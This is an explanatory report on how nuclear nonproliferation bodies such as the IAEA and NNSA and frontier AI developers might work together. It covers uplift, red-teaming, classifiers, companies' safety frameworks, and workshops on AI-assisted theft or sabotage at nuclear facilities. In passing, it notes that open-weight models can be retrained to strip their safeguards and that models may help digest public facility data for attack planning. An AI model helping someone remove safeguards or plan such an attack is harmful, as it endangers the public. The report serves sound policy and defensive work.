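# How Nuclear Nonproliferation Institutions and AI Companies Work Together

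## The nonproliferation institutions, the AI companies and what could connect them

The nuclear nonproliferation regime consists of the treaties, agencies, export-control groups and national authorities that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A wider version also covers chemical and biological weapons. In the last few years, parts of the regime have begun to work with the companies that build the most capable artificial-intelligence models. Almost anyone can use these models for help with physics and engineering, some of which is relevant to weapons, and the companies mostly lack the specialists and security clearances to tell which parts are. AI might also make some of the inspectors' work easier.

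Nuclear nonproliferation institutions and AI companies share very little history. The nuclear side is mostly governments acting under treaties from the 1950s and 1960s, while the AI companies are private firms that release new products every few months. Anyone who wants to bring them together has to know what each institution can lawfully do.

### The treaty and its bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which States began to sign in 1968 and which took effect in 1970, is central to the regime. The treaty text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other State that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon State.

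The non-nuclear-weapon States promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply (Article III). In return, Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. The nuclear-weapon States promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them (Article I), and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

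Article IV is relevant to proposals that AI models refuse to discuss nuclear matters at all. Refusing would not violate the treaty, which binds States and not software companies. But a lot of nuclear knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and weapons-related applications, and much of the world joined the regime on the understanding that the peaceful part would stay open.

Membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is nearly universal. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists Israel, India and Pakistan among the notable exceptions. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). Article X allows a state to leave if it gives three months' notice and a statement of the events that it judges have put its supreme interests at risk.

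The treaty's members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran, while a Geo News report published the day after the talks collapsed said the exact reason was not yet known. The treaty remains in force, but new treaty language about AI can't be counted on. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon States and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Cooperation with AI companies therefore has to fit within existing mandates.

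### What the IAEA may and may not do

The IAEA is older than the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in 1953, and it was founded in 1957, with its headquarters in Vienna. According to CNN, it has 181 member States, about 2,500 employees and a 35-country Board that meets five times a year. Its Statute gives it two tasks that are slightly in tension. It must promote nuclear energy and also ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the Statute's wording of the first task, which is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity.

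IAEA safeguards grew out of that duty. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material does not go to weapons. A plant operator keeps records of its material, and a national authority collects them and reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit to count and measure the material and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras so that they can tell whether anyone moved it between visits. Once a year the IAEA states what it can conclude about each State. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that safeguards work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 seals.

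The IAEA can report what it finds, but it cannot arrest, fine or disarm anyone, and its inspectors can go only where an agreement lets them. In Iran, the current example, the Agency stopped its verification work when the military attacks of June 2025 began (IAEA, 2025). In January 2026 it wrote to Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks, and the threats that continued after them, had removed the legal basis for normal inspection. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) went to the Board and, in parallel, to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, so what happens next is a political decision.

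### The basic agreement and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's access in a State depends on which agreements the State has signed. The basic one is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which Article III requires of every non-nuclear-weapon State in the treaty. A tutorial by the NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington policy institute) explains that these agreements follow a standard IAEA text and apply to all nuclear material in all of a State's peaceful activities. In practice, though, inspectors go mainly to the places where the State has said it keeps material. The agreement allows special inspections elsewhere, but the IAEA has very rarely requested them.

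After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a safeguards agreement with the IAEA was in force. In response, the IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A State that accepts one must tell the IAEA about its fuel-cycle research, its uranium mines, and its manufacture and export of certain sensitive equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can then visit these places, usually at a day's notice, under what the IAEA calls complementary access. The State may ask for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the verification.

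Roughly, the basic agreement lets the IAEA check what a State has declared, and the Additional Protocol helps it look for what the State has left out. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's Board, the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, called Additional Protocols indispensable for that purpose, but they remain voluntary. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 States with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol.

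The IAEA can reach a stronger conclusion about a State that has a Protocol, though the Protocol doesn't guarantee it. In *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the findings for 2025, the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad counts 138 States with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities. This finding, called the broader conclusion, takes years to obtain. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the United Arab Emirates has now received it for a fourth year. For the other 63 States, the IAEA concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful activities, because it had not finished evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. It reached the same limited conclusion for 32 States that have only the comprehensive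 agreement.

The five nuclear-weapon States accept IAEA safeguards by voluntary offer, and only at selected facilities. Most of the leading AI developers are headquartered in two of these States, the United States and China. The U.S. and Chinese governments therefore deal with IAEA inspectors on their own territory much less than the government of Japan or Germany does.

### Why a company cannot be the IAEA's counterpart

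In all of these agreements, the IAEA's legal counterpart is a State, joined in a few cases by a regional body such as Euratom. The title of the standard text refers to agreements "between the Agency and States". The IAEA describes carrying out the agreements as a cooperative effort between itself and a State, and it settles the details of inspections with the responsible State or regional authority. A company that runs a reactor admits inspectors because national law requires it to. If it refuses, the IAEA takes the matter up with the government.

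An AI company has less standing in the safeguards system than a reactor operator because it normally holds no nuclear material. It cannot sign or break a safeguards agreement, and no such agreement gives the IAEA a role in approving AI models.

Companies also work with the IAEA in other ways. *Viewpoint*, an article by Madden, one of the Agency's own evaluators, describes Safeguards by Design, which is guidance for State authorities, reactor designers and equipment makers. Designers who think about inspection early can build in what inspectors will need and avoid an expensive refit. The IAEA can also sign a Practical Arrangement, a written framework for cooperation with an outside organisation. IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions one with the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, on using a shared platform for AI. It also names Purdue University and a fusion centre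 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as Collaborating Centres on AI. All these forms of cooperation depend on the IAEA wanting the help, and none gives outsiders a right to inspection data or a say in what the inspectors conclude.

### IAEA safeguards, nuclear security, nuclear safety and export control

The word "safeguards" causes confusion because the two communities use it differently. AI companies use it for measures built into or around an AI model to prevent misuse, and "model safeguards" is a clearer name for those. Newcomers to nuclear work also tend to confuse four fields that have different legal bases and different people in charge.

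| Field | The worry | Who is responsible | The IAEA's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | A State diverts nuclear material to weapons | The State declares and gives access; the IAEA verifies | Inspects and reports, under binding agreements |
| Nuclear security | Somebody steals material or sabotages a facility | Each State, on its own territory | Issues guidance and sends advisers when a State asks |
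| Nuclear safety | An accident exposes people to radiation | The operator, under a national regulator | Publishes standards and assists States |
| Export control | A buyer gets sensitive goods or know-how from abroad | The licensing authority of each exporting State | Receives some export data under Additional Protocols |

The IAEA has a right to inspect only for the work in the first row. According to IAEA (2025), its safety work consists largely of services that assist member States, and its security work is similar.

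National governments license nuclear exports to carry out Article III of the treaty, which forbids any member to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon State unless IAEA safeguards will cover the material. Some governments ask for more than the treaty does. The *Hiroshima Report* (2026), a survey of nuclear policies from Hiroshima Prefecture, covers whether suppliers make an Additional Protocol a condition of sale.

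### Other bodies on the nuclear side

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of nearly fifty exporting governments that agree on common lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. It formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its guidelines are not based on a treaty, and each member applies them through its own licensing system.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. A Council committee, which has no inspectors, tracks how states carry out the resolution and helps match those that need assistance with those that offer it.

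The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants, so it has long experience of checking private industry, though the legal obligation falls on the State, as with the IAEA.

In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against proliferation and nuclear terrorism. It has people who are legally allowed to know classified information about nuclear weapons, and no AI company can hire such people on the open market.

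Policy institutes, such as the NTI and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, have no official powers, but they can bring together a former inspector, a government official and an AI engineer without anyone having to negotiate an agreement first.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models that were at the frontier two years ago no longer are. The best-known developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms.

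Most people use these models over the internet, on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's parameters, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor use or cut off access, and retrain it to remove its restrictions.

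Companies try to estimate uplift, which is how much more a malicious actor can do with a model than without it. Uplift depends on what the actor already has as well as on the model, so an answer that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Nuclear weapons also require material and industrial facilities, which no chatbot can supply and which IAEA safeguards and export controls are meant to monitor.

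The IAEA does something loosely similar. For each State under review, it analyses the possible paths to weapons material and estimates how long the State would need to complete each one. It sorts the paths into those of up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more, and puts more inspection effort into the shorter ones. The estimate takes into account the State's knowledge, equipment and industrial infrastructure, so in principle a very good AI model could shorten a path by adding knowledge. But the IAEA makes its estimates for governments with engineers and a budget, while the companies worry a great deal about individuals and small groups, so an estimate made for one will not carry over to the other.

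Companies use red-teaming to find out what a model will do for a bad actor, which means they test the model by trying to make it produce harmful output. This is difficult with nuclear subjects because the tester has to know which answers are dangerous, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Companies can also run a classifier while customers are using the model. A classifier is an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, in this case concerning and benign. It will sometimes miss a concerning conversation or flag a benign one, such as a student's questions about reactor physics. Making it stricter usually means it misses fewer concerning conversations but flags more benign ones.

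Most leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that explain how they decide a model is too dangerous to release as it stands. A framework typically names some dangerous capabilities, describes how the company tests for them, and lists the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Biological weapons have usually received more attention than nuclear ones. To somebody used to IAEA agreements, a framework looks weak because the company writes it, does most of the checking and can revise it. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks, which adds some outside discipline but much less than inspection would.

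The companies' joint body is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme in which member firms and outside specialists in nuclear security, nonproliferation and disarmament work towards shared views on threat models (who might do what, and by which route), tests and countermeasures. The FMF publishes little of this work because, it says, publications on AI and nuclear threats may create "information and attention hazards", meaning they might teach an attacker something or draw attackers to an idea. This is a fair reason, but it means outsiders cannot judge the quality of the work.

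The FMF's example of misuse is an attack on a facility that processes nuclear or radiological materials. Under the table above, this is a nuclear security matter, so the first contact is the authorities of the State where the facility is located. IAEA safeguards inspectors have no mandate for it, although the IAEA's security staff may have useful general advice. A customer's request for help obtaining controlled equipment is a matter for an export-licensing authority instead. A company that goes to the IAEA first in either case can lose months.

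### Four possible links, and one that already exists

The most direct way for the two to work together is to keep AI models from helping proliferators, the States or groups that seek nuclear weapons. Nuclear specialists can tell a company which subjects are of concern, take part in red-teaming and help design model safeguards. The natural partner for a company is a national agency with access to classified knowledge. In the best-known case, the NNSA and Anthropic developed a classifier together.

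AI companies can also help the nonproliferation institutions by supplying tools for inspectors. The IAEA reports that the amount of material and the number of facilities under its safeguards keep growing, and Madden quotes the head of its safeguards department describing a working environment more "financially strained than ever before". The footage from those 1,400 cameras has to be reviewed, and the IAEA says it was already developing machine learning in 2023 to speed up that work. It mentioned AI applications for safeguards again in a later release (IAEA, 2025) and has also held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy. A supplier of such tools should expect strict terms, because states give the IAEA their data in confidence and it cannot simply upload them to a company's servers.

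A third possibility is for AI companies to report suspicious users. A company that hosts its own model may notice a series of questions that are worrying only when seen together. Deciding where to send the report is difficult. The IAEA's agreements are with States and concern nuclear material, so a police force, an intelligence service or a licensing authority will often be a more suitable recipient, but it may be in a different country from the user. The company also has to weigh the privacy of the customers it would report, most of whom will turn out to be students, engineers or novelists.

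Finally, people with long careers in inspections could advise on how to verify limits on AI itself. If governments ever agree to limit certain kinds of AI development, they will want to check each other's compliance without exposing trade or military secrets. Managed access addresses a similar problem in nuclear inspections, but it is uncertain how well it would work for AI, because inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, whereas a model's parameters are a file that anyone with access can copy.

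Somebody would have to arrange all four of these. The existing link came about for commercial reasons, because data centres use a lot of electricity and AI companies have gone to the nuclear industry to buy it. In 2024 Microsoft signed a twenty-year contract supporting the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, next to the unit that partly melted down in 1979. The same year, Google agreed to buy power from reactors that Kairos Power is developing, and Amazon invested in another reactor developer, X-energy.

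Kairos and X-energy both plan to use fuel in the form of pebbles. The IAEA is still preparing its safeguards for pebble-bed reactors, among other new types. These reactors are awkward to inspect because inspectors cannot count a stream of small moving pebbles as they would count large fuel assemblies. The electricity contracts do not themselves bring in the IAEA, because the buyer receives power and no nuclear material, and in the United States the IAEA inspects only selected facilities. The contracts do give the AI companies a stake in whether new reactors can be built and exported without trouble over inspection. However, the people who buy a company's electricity are probably not the people who test its models, and a power contract may run for years without giving the two groups a reason to meet.

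## Choosing which nuclear risks to work on

People use the phrase "AI and nuclear risk" for several problems that have little in common. A government might use AI to help hide a weapons programme, a terrorist group might ask a model for help with a crude bomb, and a thief or saboteur might use AI to prepare an attack on a nuclear facility. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that most academic writing on AI and nuclear weapons is instead about the command of existing arsenals and the risk of escalation. Those topics are mostly outside the work of the nonproliferation institutions.

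An institution and a company that want to cooperate need to choose one problem fairly early, because the choice determines which agency can help and which secrets will hinder their work. A practical way to choose is to ask what currently stops the attacker or government in question, and whether information could remove that obstacle.

### What holds each actor back

A State that wants to build nuclear weapons secretly has to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium without anyone noticing. Producing this material takes large plants that leave traces, while the final work on a weapon can be done in small buildings and is hard to observe. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore long concentrated on the material.

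Allison and Herzog think AI could weaken this arrangement by doing some of the work of scarce specialists. Much of what these specialists know is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing and seldom wrote it down. A model that could pass this knowledge on would let a government manage with fewer of them. Nobody has to build a model for this purpose, because companies already train their models to be good at mathematics, coding and science, which customers pay for.

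One serious objection, which Allison and Herzog attribute to Montgomery, is that governments have often struggled to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes because the technology was complicated and their institutions were weak. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because so many people already use it at work. They compare it to drones in Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced them became the core of the military drone effort. The comparison is limited, because flying a drone is much easier than running an enrichment plant.

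Other kinds of AI besides chatbots are also relevant. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) argues that software other industries use to spot faults and tune processes could also make the production of nuclear material cheaper and more reliable. The software works only with good data from the machines in question, so it is probably more useful to a State that already runs a civil nuclear industry than to a beginner.

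Non-State groups face a different obstacle. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that such a group probably couldn't build a modern weapon but might manage a crude device using information that is already public. On that view, the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts more weight on knowledge. It describes the expertise needed for a working weapon as considerable and classified, and also lists physical barriers, such as getting the material and equipment.

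The two positions may refer to different devices, one crude and one dependable. A group needs material to build either, but the positions lead to different work. If public information is enough, a company can do little about the device itself and should worry about access to material. If expertise is a real barrier, a model that teaches well could lower it, and only people with security clearances can check whether it does.

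Theft and sabotage depend on the security of a particular facility, including its guards, barriers and protected computer systems. Information matters more here because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) explains, that security relies partly on attackers not knowing how the facility is protected. At the highest-risk facilities, an attacker would probably still need to get inside, which no model can do for them.

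| Problem | Main obstacle | Could information from a model reduce it? | Who on the nuclear side can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A State's covert weapons programme | Producing nuclear material unnoticed | Partly, by replacing some specialists | IAEA safeguards inspectors, export-licensing authorities, intelligence agencies |
| A non-State group's crude device | Getting the material | Very little, unless it helps with a theft | Facility operators, and agencies with classified weapons knowledge |
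| Theft or sabotage at a facility | The facility's security | Partly, because security relies on some secrecy | Facility operators and national regulators |

A non-State group cannot realistically produce its own nuclear material, so it would need stolen material to build a device. Making theft harder therefore also helps prevent a crude nuclear device, and this work does not require knowing how one is built.

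### The Vienna workshops

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) followed this reasoning in 2025, when they brought AI developers and nuclear security experts together. The VCDNP is a non-governmental organisation that the Austrian foreign ministry and a Californian research centre set up in 2010. The FMF, the AI developers' industry body, paid for the series. There were two virtual meetings, in July and October, and a number of consultations with individuals and groups. (The FMF describes the series as virtual and in-person workshops, but Lackner and Kara, who wrote the VCDNP's report, list only the virtual meetings and the consultations.)

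The organisers asked which abilities of frontier models would help a thief or saboteur most, what makes nuclear security different from the security of other infrastructure, and which countermeasures would work and who could apply them. They kept the scope narrow, with two outcomes as the primary focus:

- theft of Category I nuclear material, which is the material that could lead most directly to an improvised weapon
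- sabotage of a nuclear facility with "unacceptable radiological consequences", a level that each State sets for itself and that generally means harm to people beyond the site.

The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material defines Category I material as at least 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or at least 5 kg of unirradiated uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. Regulators use such categories to apply a graded approach, in which the most dangerous material gets the strictest protection.

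The organisers left out facilities that hold only strong radioactive sources. They also left out the weaknesses of AI systems that nuclear plants use, so the results do not cover the AI products a plant operator might buy.

Starting from facilities let AI engineers and outside experts avoid the design of nuclear weapons, which they could not have discussed properly because governments classify it. Lackner and Kara suggest that this difficulty is one reason AI developers have paid less attention to nuclear weapons than to biological ones. Protecting nuclear material comes earlier in the chain, or "upstream" in the FMF's word, and people can discuss it usefully without mentioning how a device works.

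But the FMF acknowledges later in the same update that much of the important information about security arrangements, weaknesses and expected threats is also sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the facility. Choosing this topic made a first conversation possible, but a company that wants to test its model against realistic cases will run into secrets again. Many operators and governments hold these secrets, whereas weapons knowledge is held by a few national agencies.

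### What the experts concluded

The experts expected frontier models to speed up familiar kinds of attack rather than create new ones. The FMF calls AI a possible "accelerant". The experts worried mainly that a model can gather large amounts of scattered public information and draw conclusions from it. A lot of technical detail about civil nuclear facilities is public, and until recently its volume gave some protection because few people had the time or training to work through it. The experts therefore expected models to help more with preparing an attack than with carrying it out.

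Some of them questioned how much of this is new. Software could sift large amounts of data before the latest models existed, and Lackner and Kara report that uncertainty remains about what the newest generation adds. The FMF calls its list of worrying abilities preliminary and notes that the same abilities matter for other critical infrastructure. It also thinks that the nuclear sector's physical barriers and mature security rules protect it better than comparable measures protect biology or computer networks.

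All of this is expert opinion from 2025. Neither organisation reports an experiment comparing how people perform a planning task with and without a model, which would be needed to measure uplift. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Lackner and Kara warn that new risks may appear as models improve, so their doubts about novelty are best read as a judgement on the models available in 2025.

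### The State problem, which the workshops left out

Allison and Herzog, who study nuclear proliferation, start with governments. They describe a race between proliferation-enabling technologies, which make a covert nuclear programme easier to run or hide, and detection-enhancing technologies, such as better satellite sensors and software that combines different kinds of monitoring data. They expect the enabling technologies to improve smoothly because commercial demand drives them. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol.

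To see how such a race might go, they give each side a score. P(t) is the ability of a covert programme to evade detection in year t, and D(t) is the world's ability to detect it. The difference is their Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, in favour of detection. P then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits on what anyone can build. D goes up by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. The probability of detecting a programme is

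0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

which falls as the evading side gains, but never below 10 per cent. Allison and Herzog assume that States attempt a covert programme at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. They get this by giving each of about ten technically advanced States a chance of half a per cent a year, and they check it against the clandestine programmes that came to light after 1991.

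They then try three growth rates for the enabling technologies and two levels of effort on detection. The larger effort adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. In some runs, they also assume that a big lead for the evading side tempts more States, which can raise the rate of attempts up to fourfold. Each run gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

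| Enabling technologies double every | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more States tempted | Large early upgrades, more States tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts corresponds to a 33 per cent chance of at least one, and 1.44 corresponds to 76 per cent. At the slowest growth rate, large early upgrades to detection remove almost all of the risk. At the middle rate they remove about half of it, or nearly two-thirds if more States are tempted. At the fastest rate they barely help unless more States are tempted, and even then a lot of risk remains. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI progresses very fast, governments would get more from restricting the enabling technologies, or from giving States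 fewer reasons to want a bomb.

They rightly call the model a heuristic and not a forecast, because its results depend heavily on its inputs. The chance of detection falls sharply as the evading side gains ground, from about 98 per cent when it is 10 points behind to about 12 per cent when it is 10 points ahead. Without the extra temptation, the expected number is therefore roughly 0.045 for each year left in the decade after the evading side takes the lead.

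Under Allison and Herzog's formulas, with a seven-month doubling time, the evading side takes the lead after about 1.1 years with ordinary upgrades and 1.4 years with large ones. The whole programme of new detectors delays this by about four months, because the formulas let the evading side's score climb to 120 while the other side's stops at 82. The reassuring 0.00 at the slowest rate is fragile for the same reason, since the evading side would take the lead after about 10.3 years, just outside the period they examine.

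The seven-month figure is also doubtful. It comes from how fast some AI capabilities have been doubling, and the ability to build and conceal an enrichment plant may not grow nearly that fast. The point about timing holds despite these objections. If detection improves only after a crisis, it may be too late. Allison and Herzog find that when enabling technology is growing fast, a detection upgrade two years earlier is worth more than one twice as large.

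Guards and fences protect material from outsiders but do not stop a government from using its own plant to make weapons, so a project on theft and sabotage misses this problem. Model safeguards are weaker here too, because a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Some States also hedge by building up nuclear skills legally in a civil programme and leaving the decision about weapons for later. An engineer in such a programme asks the same questions as any other nuclear engineer, so a classifier cannot infer the government's intentions from them.

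The more promising responses to the State problem are detection and export control. Allison and Herzog want governments, the IAEA and technology companies to develop detection tools together. Under a proposal by He and Degtyarev, export controls would cover sensitive production data and the computing infrastructure behind AI, because the two think open algorithms are impossible to police. This work needs different people from those who met in the Vienna series. The series' narrow scope was reasonable for a first project, as long as nobody cites "accelerant rather than new threat" as a finding about governments, since the experts were discussing thieves and saboteurs.

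### How the developers' frameworks treat nuclear risk

In the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, nuclear risk has become less prominent since 2023, although the two companies treat it differently.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI tracked nuclear threats in the same category as chemical, biological and radiological ones. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical risks from that group. Nuclear and radiological risk became a "research category", which means OpenAI studies it but has set no capability threshold that would trigger fixed safeguards. If a model did turn out to help someone develop such a threat, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI's description of the nuclear risk includes speeding up the development of a nuclear threat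 "while remaining undetected", so it can cover a State's covert programme.

OpenAI also published the five tests that a risk must pass before the company tracks it:

- There is a plausible path from the model to the harm.
- Somebody can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is "net new", so that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to undo.

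These tests are useful to anyone choosing a shared problem, whether or not they care about OpenAI's categories. All three nuclear problems could be severe, and there is a plausible scenario for each. Measuring them is harder, because only people with clearances can test weapons knowledge, and the FMF says companies lack the realistic information about facilities that they would need to design good tests or set thresholds. It adds that nuclear security, unlike biology or chemistry, has few pieces of knowledge that are dangerous on their own. Whether the problems pass the "net new" test is less clear. The Vienna experts doubted that the newest models add much to slightly older ones, but OpenAI compares with 2021, before most of these models existed. By that standard, the ability to digest large numbers of public documents may well count as new.

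In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists nuclear attacks among the risks it covers, but its two higher tiers for weapons describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI says it mainly builds safeguards against those. OpenAI says it treats nuclear weapons separately because of the classified knowledge and physical barriers involved, and that they "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It promises further research and talks with national security officials.

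Anthropic's thresholds have changed more than OpenAI's. In 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced States, which came closer to addressing the risk from States than anything in OpenAI's tiers. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the weapons thresholds in the July version (Anthropic, 2026) name only chemical and biological weapons. That version lists "weapons development" as one example under a broad heading about AI that automates the work of large research teams, but under that heading Anthropic for now tests only for the automation of AI research.

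The companies' work does not always match these documents. Anthropic developed its nuclear classifier with the NNSA, although its current policy has no nuclear threshold. OpenAI's policy has a nuclear heading, but the company says most of its work is in other areas. A nuclear agency considering either company as a partner should ask which model safeguards are running and who tests them, and ask again after each policy revision. According to Axios, OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its treatment of nuclear risk may change again.

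Neither company has a separate category for the security of nuclear facilities. The risk falls somewhere between their weapons and cybersecurity categories. OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers, for example, cover attacks on well-defended critical systems, which would include some forms of sabotage. A company may therefore already have a team doing relevant work that has never spoken to a nuclear expert.

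### Who should do the work

Lackner and Kara argue that both sides must share the work, but that responsibility will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear side. The FMF considers it very uncertain which industry is better placed to act, but suggests that strengthening facilities may be a better use of effort than focusing on what the models can do.

The FMF paid for the workshops, and its member companies would benefit if others did most of the work. Lackner and Kara state that their conclusions are their own, and Lackner used to be a senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA. So there is no particular reason to think they were favouring the industry, but their arguments are still worth checking.

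One convincing argument is that facilities are too varied and too secretive for an AI developer to foresee every way of misusing a model against them. Only the operator and the regulator know what an outsider could learn about a given plant and whether it would matter. They can also change the plant, which the developer can't.

An attacker can disable the safeguards on an open-weight model, and some developers may not include adequate ones. A facility therefore has to be secure against an attacker who has an unrestricted model, whatever the more careful companies do. This seems right as a rule for planning security, and a regulator could adopt it now.

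The developers' share may still be substantial. A developer can test a model before publishing its parameters and withhold them if the results are bad. Restrictions on hosted models also help whenever those models are more capable than the ones anyone can download, because they give nuclear facilities time to adapt. Operators need that time because they are heavily regulated and cannot rebuild their security every few months. Developers might also remove certain material from their training data, which could make even an open-weight model less useful to an attacker, though the FMF calls the effectiveness of this an open question.

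The measures that fall to the nuclear side also have drawbacks. Lackner and Kara recommend better control of data, stronger cybersecurity, closer attention to suppliers and staff, and security plans that cover physical and digital protection together. They also want each State to discuss how much information about its facilities should be public. Much of that information comes from licence applications, environmental reviews and court cases, and people who live near a plant use it to check whether the plant is safe. Publishing less would make that harder and would not remove documents already in circulation.

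A workable division gives each party the tasks it can control. Developers would stop their models from reconstructing non-public details of sensitive areas, which is Lackner and Kara's example of a developer's task. Even so, operators would plan for an attacker who has a model that can do this, and regulators would review what they publish. Developers would still need someone to tell them which details are sensitive, which is one reason Lackner and Kara call for standing informal channels between the AI and nuclear communities.

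The balance is different for a State's covert programme. Allison and Herzog also worry about open-weight models, but they want governments to bring these models under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group for arms and dual-use goods. In their fastest scenario, controls on AI help more than better detection does. That would put much more of the burden on AI developers and the governments that regulate them, because better security at nuclear facilities can't stop a State from using its own facilities.

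## Why the two communities seldom meet, and how contact has been arranged

Before 2025, nuclear security experts and AI developers had very little to do with each other. Lackner and Kara warn that either group will go wrong if it works alone, because the developers don't know the nuclear sector and the nuclear experts may misjudge what the models can do. The separation extends beyond nuclear security. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Jones (2025) describes the AI proposals from governments, international bodies, companies and civil society as "siloed".

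A good invitation can overcome some of these obstacles, but people on the nuclear side can still go to prison for revealing nuclear secrets.

### Nuclear secrets and who controls them

The main US law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which protects a category called Restricted Data. This covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Anything the government has declassified is exempt, which is why universities can teach reactor physics. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. A person needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to see Restricted Data.

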